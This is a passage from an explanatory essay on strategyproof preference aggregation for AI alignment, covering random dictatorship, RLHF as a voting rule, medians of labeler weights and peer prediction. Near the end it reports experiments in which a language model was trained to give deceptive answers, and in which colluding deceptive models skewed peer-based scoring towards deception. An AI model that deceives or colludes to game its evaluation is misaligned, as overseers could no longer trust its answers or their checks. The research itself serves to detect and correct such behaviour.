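Screening also gives power to whoever draws up the list. If the participants draw it up, they can vote tactically at that stage. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that choose a shortlist, perhaps by lottery, and leave the final choice to a later stage. If voters may have their own views about which shortlisted options are more likely to win, the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is again a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and shortlists only their favourite. If voters think all shortlisted options are equally likely to win, and there are at least four options,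 the rule can also draw two people and shortlist both their favourites.

Another reply is to hold many small draws, picking a new participant's view for each of a chatbot's conversations. The person with appalling views would then govern about 1% of conversations instead of having a 1% chance of governing them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a related idea, in which developers train several versions of a model to reflect different outlooks and choose among them at random, so that the answers preserve the population's diversity.

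Whether people stay honest then depends on what they care about. Take the three panelists who want caution levels of 20, 30 and 70. If the third judges each conversation separately, she should report 70, because any other number would make the conversations she governs worse in her eyes. But over thousands of conversations, the model's average caution will be very close to the mean of the three reports. If she cares about that average, she has the same reason to exaggerate as when the answers were averaged. Each draw must also keep connected propositions together, or the contradictions in the table above will return.

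The organisers could draw a panel instead of a single person. Suppose 10% of a large population holds an extreme view on a yes-or-no question. If one person is drawn, the chance that an extremist decides is 10%. If a panel of nine decides by majority, extremists control the decision only if they hold at least five seats, which has a probability of about 0.09%.

The panel can safely use a majority vote or the median on a single question, but with connected propositions it faces the same problem as the original panel of three. Gibbard's theorem also applies here, since drawing a panel and then counting its votes mixes voting with chance. If people may rank three or more options in any order, every method of combining the panel's ballots that respects unanimity will sometimes let someone gain by lying, unless the whole procedure amounts to a random dictatorship. The panel could avoid this by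 picking one member at random to decide, but then the extremists' chance returns to 10%.

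## Training a model on feedback from people who may misreport

The participants discussed so far vote on written options. In RLHF, labelers instead compare a model's answers, and their choices shape the model through two stages of training.

### From comparisons to behaviour

In the first stage, the developer chooses the reward model's scores so that they predict the labelers' picks. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

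Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people pick each one half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, it predicts that people pick that answer 73% of the time, and if the gap is three points, 95% of the time.

In the ideal case, the second stage multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to one. β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If β is 10 and one answer scores half a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 148, so small changes in the scores can change behaviour a lot.

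Although a labeler can't write "much better" on a single comparison, she can exaggerate a preference over many comparisons, because more consistent choices lead to a higher estimate of its strength. If she mildly prefers cautious answers and would honestly pick them 73% of the time, picking them every time makes her preference look far stronger. She can also lie about which of two answers she prefers.

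### Why Borda count invites lies, and when it doesn't

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the first stage ranks answers by Borda count. It assumes that the developer knows exactly how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, and can give every answer its own score. An answer's Borda score is then the probability that a random labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) improves the predictions, which requires

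Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rivals z.

Each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate increases with the answer's reward, r(y), so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

The colour example from the previous section shows how this gives people a reason to misreport. Red had 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, and three people ranked blue first and red second. If one of them claims to prefer green to red but answers truthfully on every comparison involving blue, red and blue tie. If two of them do this, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5.

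The lie works because the model always gives the top-scoring answer. Under the randomised Borda rule from the previous section, one blue supporter's lie would leave blue's chance at 6/15, lower red's from 7/15 to 6/15 and raise green's from 2/15 to 3/15. She would only have shifted probability from her second choice to her third. The incentive to lie therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores as well as how it fits them.

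Some developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, a method known as Copeland's rule. Under this rule, Blue would win without any lying. But Copeland's rule is not a dictatorship, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, people can also gain by lying in some cases with three or more answers.

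### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who try to steer the final model. Each answer has d known features, such as its length or its number of warnings. Labeler i values an answer at the weighted sum of its features, using her own vector of weights θᵢ. Each of the k labelers gets a fixed list of n pairs of answers to compare. An honest labeler picks answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from her true weights. A strategic labeler can choose any other weights and label as if they were hers. The developer wants the final model to maximize the average value across labelers, while each labeler wants it to maximize value by her own true weights.

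Suppose two labelers value an answer's two features with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can give answer A, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer B, with features (3/4, 0). If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so a developer who maximises the total chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to the first labeler. If she labels as though her weights were (1, −1), A's apparent total falls to 1/2 and B's stays at 3/4, so the developer chooses B, which is worth 3/4 to her. The same kind of lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the value to the worst-off labeler.

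A single strategic labeler can do much more damage than this. The proof uses a case like this one, with eleven labelers and three features. Ten labelers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature only. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature only, and nobody cares about the third. Answer A has features (0.99, 0, 0) and answer B has (0, 0.01, 1). If everyone labels honestly, A's total is 0.99 and B's is 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler pretends to put all her weight on the third feature, B's apparent total rises to 1 and B wins. She gains 0.01, and the others together lose 0.99.

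In the example, one labeler's lie succeeds because the method lets her report a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. It would have failed if the other ten labelers had also held weights of 1 and no one could report a higher weight.

### The price of a full guarantee

A developer could use a strategyproof method, under which no labeler gains by misreporting. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, the guarantee is at most 1%.

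The proof turns elections into training problems. It uses one question with several possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof training method that always settles on one answer is then also a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either it is a dictatorship or at most two answers can ever win. If labeler 1 is the dictator, she might value her favourite answer at 1 and a second answer at just under 1, while the other k − 1 labelers value the second answer at 1 and her favourite at almost nothing. The method then picks her favourite, which has a total value of about 1, even though the second answer has a total value of almost k. If only two answers can win, the labelers may all consider both nearly worthless.

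Random dictatorship does no better in the worst case. If each of k labelers has a private favourite worth 1 and they all share a second choice worth just under 1, the total value is about 1 whoever is drawn, while the shared choice would have given almost k. The published proof treats all lotteries as mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two answers. But Gibbard's theorem also allows other one-person rules, such as tossing a coin between the chosen labeler's top two answers, which would pick the shared answer half the time. These rules also do badly when each labeler ranks the shared answer below a long list of private favourites, all worth nearly 1.

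### Taking the median of each feature

The 1/k proof relies on answers that exclude each other. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Formally, the average feature vectors that the model can produce must fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. If warnings and detail can each range from −1 to 1, the model must be able to reach every combination of the two.

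Suppose that is so, and three labelers have these weights:

| | Warnings | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Labeler 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

The developer sets a feature to 1 if the group's weight on it is positive and to −1 if the weight is negative. If everyone reports honestly, the developer sets both features to 1 whether the group's weight is the average or the median of the reports. Labeler 3 values this outcome at −1 + 2 = 1.

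Under averaging, labeler 3 can report −4 on warnings instead of −1. The average weight on warnings then falls to −1/3, the developer sets warnings to −1, and the result is now worth 3 to her. The total value to all three labelers falls from 3 to −1. Labeler 2 can misreport the weight on detail in the same way. Under the median, neither lie has any effect. If labeler 3 lied, the weights on warnings would be 2, 1 and −4, and the median would still be 1. As with the caution levels earlier, she could move the median only in the direction she doesn't want.

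In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, does this in five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons, choosing the weights that make her labels most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights she labeled by. The region shrinks as she labels more comparisons.
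3. Pick one point from each region and take the median of each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Value each policy the model could follow by the least favourable median in that set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest value.

Lying can still pay a little, because an estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more than a constant times

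κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κᵢ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the things the model might do. A labeler can protect herself against errors by exaggerating her weights without changing their signs. The researchers show that this kind of exaggeration does not weaken their welfare guarantee.

That guarantee limits how far the average value falls short of the best possible. The shortfall is at most a constant times

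√(d · log(k/δ)/k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is large if the labelers' comparisons reveal little about the best policy. The first term covers the difference between the median and the average, and the second covers estimation error. The second term grows with the number of labelers, so if a developer doubles k, each labeler needs about four times as many comparisons to keep it from growing.

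The first term is too optimistic for some populations. It shrinks as labelers are added only if the median weight approaches the mean, as it does when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose two-thirds of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and the other third put −10. The median is 1 and the mean is −2.7, so the method will get the sign wrong however many people take part. The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed.

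### Describing a model by its effects

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that people value answers by weighted features, but they study what a trained model does in use. They picture the model choosing between two options in each of many situations. Let αz be the features of the first option minus those of the second in situation z. A model with weights θ picks the first option with probability σ(αz · θ). Its impact vector is

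ψ(θ) = the average of αz · (σ(αz · θ) − 1/2) over situations z.

The vector ψ measures how much more of each feature the model provides than coin flips would. A person with weights θₙ gets a welfare of θₙ · ψ, which is the sum of each feature's weight times its entry in ψ.

For example, suppose the three labelers above judge a model that faces two kinds of situation equally often. The first option has one more unit of warnings in one kind and one more unit of detail in the other. A model that always takes the first option has the impact (1/4, 1/4), which is what labeler 1 wants. Labeler 2 wants (1/4, −1/4) and labeler 3 wants (−1/4, 1/4).

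Random dictatorship would pick one labeler at random and deploy her ideal model, so the expected impact is the average of the three ideal models' impacts, (1/12, 1/12). A single model can have the same impact by taking the first option two-thirds of the time in both kinds of situation. Its weights are (ln 2, ln 2), because σ(ln 2) = 2/3. Labeler 3 can't change this by exaggerating her dislike of warnings, since only the direction of her preference counts.

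Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any random dictatorship, a single set of model parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close to it. The lottery's weights, which are equal in this example, have to be set before anyone reports. A later section covers who should set them.

The lottery and the single model are equal only in expected welfare. The single model makes a fresh random choice each time, so its answers can contradict each other, as they did for the panel of three with separate draws. People who care about consistent answers would not be indifferent between the two.

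Random dictatorship belongs to a family of strategyproof rules called voting by issues. For each situation, every participant votes for one of the two options, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of choosing the first. An extra vote for an option must never make it less likely, and an option that everyone votes for must be chosen. Majority rule in every situation meets both conditions. These rules are strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over situations, and in each one a false vote can only help the option she likes less. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule them out, because it applies when people can have any preferences, and weighted features allow far fewer.

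### How much welfare the lottery gives up

Suppose 99 people mildly dislike a warning and give it a weight of −1 each, while one person relies on it and gives it a weight of 200. The weights add up to 101, so the best model always gives the warning. The random dictatorship gives it only 1% of the time, which produces less total welfare than flipping a coin would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee in their setting.

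This seems to conflict with the 1/k limit, which random dictatorship reaches when no answer is worth less than zero to anyone. In that case, each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite answer and loses nothing otherwise. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to coin flips, so a person's welfare can fall below zero, and one person's large loss can cancel out everyone else's gains.

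The losses were smaller on real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to people's recorded choices about who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a car should spare in the Moral Machine's trolley problems, and which of two model answers is better. The last set, Community Alignment, included 2,387 annotators. For each dataset they calculated how much welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would lose compared with the best model for the group:

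| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

A margin of 0.60 means that people split 80 to 20 on average. The lottery loses less welfare where people agree more, but even among the annotators of model answers it gives up a quarter of the possible welfare. It also spreads welfare more evenly than the other models compared, at least when people choose consistently. On Community Alignment, the lottery still left some people worse off than coin flips would, as did the best model for the group and ordinary RLHF. These figures were calculated as if the recorded choices were honest, so they measure the welfare lost by protecting against lying and don't show how common lying is.

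The median method's welfare bound guarantees nothing useful for data like this. The annotators made 57 comparisons each on average, and the researchers used 15 features, so the factor k · √(d/n) in the bound's second term is about 1,200.

### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can be strategyproof, which is surprising for a method that amounts to Borda count. If situations have the same distribution in training as in use, the fitted model has the same impact as drawing a labeler at random in each situation and letting her choose. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, this is voting by issues, and nobody gains by lying. If each labeler is also equally likely to label each situation, it is random dictatorship. The three labelers' pooled labels would favour more warnings two-thirds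 of the time and more detail two-thirds of the time, and training on them would produce the weights (ln 2, ln 2).

The same method is manipulable when labels are noisy. Suppose the three labelers choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If all are honest, 63% of the labels favour more warnings, and the trained model gives more warnings 63% of the time. If labeler 3 always picks the answer with fewer warnings, that figure drops to 54%. She gains by exaggerating, but she does so only by picking the answer she prefers every time, which few people would call lying. No other misreport would help her more in this model. The proof that noisy RLHF is manipulable is therefore less worrying than it sounds, because the best manipulation leads to the case where RLHF is strategyproof.

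The results differ because they make different assumptions:

| Method | Labels | How the developer uses the fit | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, with a separate score for every answer (Borda count) | Exact shares of people preferring each answer | The model gives the top-scoring answer | Yes |
| Separate weights for each labeler, combined by the average or the worst-off labeler | Noisy, so they reveal how strongly people feel | The model follows the best policy for the combined weights | Yes |
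| Pooled labels, weighted features, training situations that match use | Noisy | The model chooses between two options at random, with the fitted probabilities | Yes, by exaggerating |
| The same | Noiseless | The same | No |

The last-column entries for Borda count and noiseless pooled labels are more similar than they look. If every answer has its own feature, drawing a pair of answers and letting a random labeler choose between them is the same as the randomised Borda rule, which is strategyproof. Labelers can gain by lying once the developer trains the model to give whichever answer scores highest.

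Real chatbots are closer to the first row of the table than to the last. A chatbot writes its own answer instead of choosing between two, and developers usually train it to seek high scores. Training questions may also differ from the ones users ask. A labeler then loses nothing by lying about questions that never come up in use, and her lies can still shift the weights.

### What the proofs leave out

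All these guarantees concern one labeler who lies while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Labelers who coordinate their lies can still gain. Suppose one labeler puts weights of 3 on warnings and 1 on detail, and another puts −1 and −3. Under voting by issues, with equal chances of being drawn, each can vote the other's way on the feature she cares about less, giving up 1 for every 3 she gains. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists resistance to strategic coalitions as an unsolved problem for learned voting rules.

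The guarantees also require that people's preferences fit the features. In tests on held-out choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that weighted features predicted 88% of choices about kidneys, 75% of choices about model answers and 60% of choices in the Moral Machine. Guessing would get 50% in each case. Richer features can help, but some preferences don't fit any list of features. For example, a person who wants a model to give warnings in about 30% of its answers cares about its overall behaviour, so her welfare is not a sum over separate choices. If the model currently gives more warnings than she wants, she has a reason to overstate her view.

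A simple reward model can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Halpern and colleagues report that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, training can rank one answer above another even though every labeler prefers the second. The model has to use one set of weights for all comparisons, so training may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit the rest better.

Finally, both papers assume a fixed set of comparisons. Developers often collect labels in several rounds, using answers from the latest version of the model, so the labels from one round affect which answers people compare in the next. A labeler might accept a worse result in the first round to get a better choice of answers in the second. Hao and Duan, cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues, study labelers who report one after another while the developer gradually gives more weight to the most accurate labeler. This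 works only if the developer can tell who is accurate. Other researchers have proposed paying labelers so that honesty is in their interest. A later section considers whether payments can outweigh what people stand to gain from the model itself.

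## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other people's answers

Lotteries and medians can make lying pointless, but they don't reward anyone for thinking hard. Peer prediction scores each person's answer by its statistical relation to other people's answers. An organiser can therefore reward honesty even on a question with no answer key, such as "Should a chatbot explain how to pick a lock?" The methods below assume that participants care only about their scores, but a later section drops that assumption.

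### Paying for agreement

The simplest method, output agreement, pays a participant when her answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces the method to a 2004 computer game in which two players labeled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

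On questions of value, this method rewards people for hiding minority views. Suppose 25% of participants think the chatbot should explain lock-picking. People's own views affect their guesses about others, so a participant who thinks it should expects a peer to say yes with probability 0.4, while one who thinks it shouldn't puts that probability at 0.2. If a match pays 1, a participant in the minority expects 0.4 from answering honestly and 0.6 from saying no. If everyone in the minority lies, the developer sees a unanimous panel even though a quarter of its members disagree.

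The organiser can fix this by dividing the reward for a match by the overall frequency of the matched answer. A match on yes then pays 1/0.25 = 4, and a match on no pays 1/0.75 = 1.33. Someone whose honest answer is yes expects 1.6 from answering honestly and 0.8 from lying. Someone whose honest answer is no expects 1.07 from answering honestly and 0.8 from lying.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule, known as the peer truth serum, and the condition it needs. For each answer, people who hold it must assign a higher probability to a peer giving it than people who don't hold it. That is true here, where the probabilities are 0.4 against 0.2 for yes and 0.8 against 0.6 for no. Scoring by plain agreement needs a stronger condition, that all participants think their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give. This condition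 fails if anyone knows she is in the minority.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 with a different method. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays for probability forecasts so that people expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Witkowski and Parkes, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give the quadratic rule as an example. If y is the forecast probability of an event, the payment is

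2y − y² if the event happens, and 1 − y² if it doesn't.

Someone who believes the probability is p loses (p − y)² on average by forecasting y instead.

Participants only have to say yes or no, because the organiser turns their answers into forecasts. She treats "yes" as a forecast that a peer will say yes with probability 0.4, treats "no" as a forecast of 0.2, and scores the forecast against the peer's actual answer. Participants whose honest answer is yes expect a score of 0.76 if they tell the truth and 0.72 if they lie. Those whose honest answer is no expect 0.84 if they tell the truth and 0.80 if they lie.

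The organiser therefore has to know the figures 0.4 and 0.2 in advance. The method assumes that all participants start from the same beliefs (a common prior), and that the organiser knows these beliefs and how people revise them in light of their own opinions. Lehmann thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real applications. If the organiser's figures are wrong, people may score better by answering dishonestly. For example, if people whose honest answer is yes put the probability at 0.28, they do better by saying no, because 0.2 is closer to their belief than 0.4. The Bayesian truth serum, covered in the next section, avoids this problem by asking participants to predict each other's answers.

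### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If people answer many similar questions, the organiser can use their answers to measure how often they would agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed this in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. A participant gains one point if her answer to a question matches a peer's answer to the same question, and loses one point if it matches the peer's answer to a different question.

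Suppose the figures above apply to a series of questions. Two honest people agree on the same question with probability 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.7. Their answers to two different questions match with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. An honest person therefore scores 0.7 − 0.625 = 0.075 on average. Someone who says no to everything matches an honest peer 75% of the time in both comparisons, so she scores 0.

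A later version, correlated agreement, allows more than two possible answers. It also gives credit for different answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". But if two answers earn credit in all the same cases, participants have no reason to distinguish between them.

These methods suit labelers who compare hundreds of pairs of answers, but not a panel that votes once on a few very different principles, because the penalty makes sense only if the questions are interchangeable.

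### Equilibria in which nobody reveals anything

In this example, honesty is an equilibrium under every method except plain agreement, meaning no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Random dictatorship gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is best there whatever the others do. Peer prediction also has equilibria in which the answers are worthless. For example, if everyone else says no to every question, an honest yes will never match anyone else's answer.

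The table shows the average reward in the lock-picking example:

| Method | Everyone honest | Everyone says no | Everyone says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement divided by frequencies fixed in advance | 1.20 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Quadratic scoring rule | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first three methods, participants who coordinate on giving the same answer to every question can earn more than honest ones. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium in peer prediction.

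The organiser compares answers only with each other, so researchers cannot remove all the uninformative equilibria, but they have found ways to make them less attractive. If the organiser calculates the frequencies from the answers she actually receives, a blanket answer pays 1 and honesty pays 1.2. Jurca and Faltings showed in 2009 that with at least four participants, she can pay the most for agreeing with most but not all peers, so that unanimous answers earn little. If she subtracts the agreement expected by chance, blanket answers earn nothing. Participants who all swap yes and no would still earn exactly as much as honest ones, though they would find this harder to coordinate.

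### What people do when they play

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people find these equilibria. They recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a Halloween game. In each round, the players visited a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's made up 20% of the candies in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy and then claimed to have either an M&M or a gummy bear. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. A game lasted 20 rounds, or 30 under the fourth payment rule.

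| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | What happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Three players; matching on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | Everyone claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; at most 5% reached the honest equilibrium |
| Three players; either match pays $1.50 | $0.98 | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; under 4% reached the honest equilibrium |
| Four players; unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | Under 5% of games settled on a three-to-one split; none reached the honest equilibrium |
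| Four players; unanimity pays only $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% of games became unanimous; none reached the honest equilibrium |
| One player; a flat $0.90 per round | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

The third and fourth rules discouraged collusion, but only 20% and 16% of players, respectively, were truthful throughout. Under the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand.

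The experiment made peer prediction look worse than it might in practice. As Lehmann points out, players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate, and honesty took no effort. Players on flat pay also played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with and no reason to lie, whereas a panelist who wants a particular policy does have a reason to lie.

In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) describe an experiment in which farmers in India reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. When the farmers weren't paid for accuracy, they lied in favour of family and friends. Paying for accuracy improved their reports. Payments based on a peer-based rule, a variant of the Bayesian truth serum, worked about as well as payments based on checking the reports against the facts later.

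Other tests are encouraging but limited. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets in online polls. Lehmann also describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts under different payment schemes. Those paid for matching the predictions of expert forecasters were more accurate than those with no incentive, and nearly as accurate as those paid for being right. But this scheme works because people expect experts to be close to the truth. On a question of values, it would pay people to guess what the experts value. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence for them is sparse and generally weak.

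### When people care about more than the average score

The guarantees so far concern average scores. But a developer may rehire only labelers who score above some threshold, and then maximizing the average may not be a labeler's best strategy. For example, suppose the developer uses the peer truth serum with a single question and rehires only people who score 4. A labeler whose honest answer is no can never score 4 by saying no, but she has a 20% chance of it if she says yes.

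Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If S is the participant's score, then for every threshold t and every lie,

Pr(S ≥ t if she is honest) ≥ Pr(S ≥ t if she lies),

provided that the peer is honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, however much she cares about risk or cut-offs.

A lottery can turn any truthful method with bounded scores into one that meets this requirement. The organiser converts the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. In the example, dividing the score by 4 gives the no-holder a 0.27 probability of winning if she is honest and 0.20 if she lies. But the lottery adds a lot of noise. For plain agreement over 100 questions, a single draw makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a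 separate draw for each group recovers some of this sensitivity.

For yes-or-no questions, the researchers offer a method called enforced agreement, which needs no lottery for the prize. The organiser decides in advance how many yeses and noes each participant should end up with. If someone gives too many noes, the organiser changes randomly chosen ones to yes before counting matches with a peer.

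Suppose someone answers 100 questions like the lock-picking one, and her honest answers would be 25 yeses and 75 noes. Under plain agreement, she expects 70 matches if she is honest and 75 if she always says no. If the organiser enforces 25 yeses, 25 of her blanket noes become yeses on random questions, and she expects only 62.5 matches, compared with 70 if she is honest.

Enforced agreement meets the stronger requirement only for questions with two possible answers, and it needs the same condition as the peer truth serum. It also doesn't prevent collusion. The organiser adjusts only the answers of the person she is scoring, so if everyone says no to everything, each person gets 75 matches.

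Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated workers, using patterns of agreement from two real datasets, one of labels for chemical compounds and one of labels for the mood of tweets. In one simulation, with 50 workers and 500 tasks, enforced agreement combined with a bonus for high scores produced a given level of effort at the lowest cost. These results provide little evidence about how real people would respond to having their answers changed.

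### Rankings

Developers often want people to rank a model's answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring people by plain agreement with their peers can work for rankings under conditions where it would often fail for yes-or-no questions. For each pair of items, a participant gains a point for every peer who orders the pair the same way and loses a point for every peer who orders it the opposite way. If she ranks three answers X, Y, Z and a peer ranks them Y, X, Z, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she gets 1 point from that peer.

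The proof assumes that the items have an underlying order and that everyone sees it with some error. It also assumes that people have no reason to expect any item to rank above another before looking at them, and that each person is more likely to see a pair in the right order than in the wrong one. So someone who thinks X is better than Y should expect a peer to agree, whatever else she has noticed. Under these assumptions, honesty meets the stochastic dominance requirement, even if participants differ in accuracy.

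The method also offers a defence against collusion. Participants could agree to submit the same fixed ranking, such as the order shown on the screen. This plan fails if the organiser shuffles the items separately for each person. Honesty then pays more than any other strategy except everyone reversing their entire ranking, which pays the same.

The researchers simulated 25 participants ranking 30 items, and honest rankings scored higher across the whole distribution, as the theory predicts. They also used real people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. A person's actual ranking usually scored higher than a random one, though not at every threshold. The sushi data resemble a vote on values more closely than the simulations do, because people who like different sushi aren't making errors about one true order.

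This difference matters for AI values. Suppose a labeler prefers cautious answers and knows that only 30% of her peers do. When she compares a cautious answer with a more forthcoming one, she expects to score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per peer if she answers honestly and +0.4 if she lies. The proof rules out this case by assuming that her own preference is evidence of what others prefer.

### Training and testing language models

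Researchers have also used peer prediction on language models themselves. Nobody has to explain the rules to a model, because training pushes it towards whatever answers score well. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. If Aₛ is the answer being scored and Aₜ is the other answer, the score is

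log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ).

The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. In the lock-picking example, one person's yes raises the probability of a peer's yes from 0.25 to 0.4, so if the peer says yes, the score is log 1.6.

In the training experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using an expert with 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

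Small experts often detected deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large expert can predict the second answer without the first, while a small one has to rely on the first, so a misleading first answer harms the small expert's predictions more and gets a lower score.

Collusion was a problem here too. With four participating models and one 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favored honest answers when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers when two or three were. Results were better with a smaller expert, but still mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

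The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers could discover this because their questions had known answers, but a developer who scored answers about values could not check accuracy this way.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. The method scores a pair of judges by counting how often both say yes (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c), and neither does (d), then calculating ad − bc. With the lock-picking figures and 100 questions, honest judges get 10 · 60 − 15 · 15 = 375, while a judge that always says no gets 0. The full method multiplies the scores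 from two separate batches of questions, which keeps the expected score from being negative. It improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on standard tests. However, the theoretical results apply to judges whose behaviour is kept close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting, so they don't show that judges that start out colluding would become honest.

### If everyone asks the same chatbot

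Participants can also coordinate without planning to if they can all see an easy clue that has little to do with the question. Shuffling and chance corrections don't help in that case. Chen, Feng and colleagues give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. Labelers could similarly prefer whichever answer is longer.

A chatbot can supply such a clue for almost any question. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a study in which up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarization task. Suppose everyone on a panel copies the same chatbot, which says yes to 25% of the questions. Their answers to the same question always match, and their answers to different questions match 62.5% of the time by chance. Subtracting 0.625 from 1 gives them a score of 0.375, five times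 what honest participants earn.

As a remedy, the same paper proposes using conditioned mutual information, which measures how much two people's answers reveal about each other once the chatbot's answer is known. A simple version would compare two participants' answers only within groups of questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. If everyone copies the chatbot, all answers within a group are identical, so agreement minus chance agreement is 1 − 1 = 0.

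The organiser has to know which clue people are using and have the chatbot's answers to the same questions. The correction can also be unfair, because someone who thinks carefully and happens to agree with the chatbot every time also earns nothing.

### Whether moral judgments share a signal

Peer prediction treats each answer as a signal of something that other people's answers also reflect. When the answers are claims about a model's accuracy, that something could be its actual accuracy. It is less obvious what a moral judgment could be a signal of.

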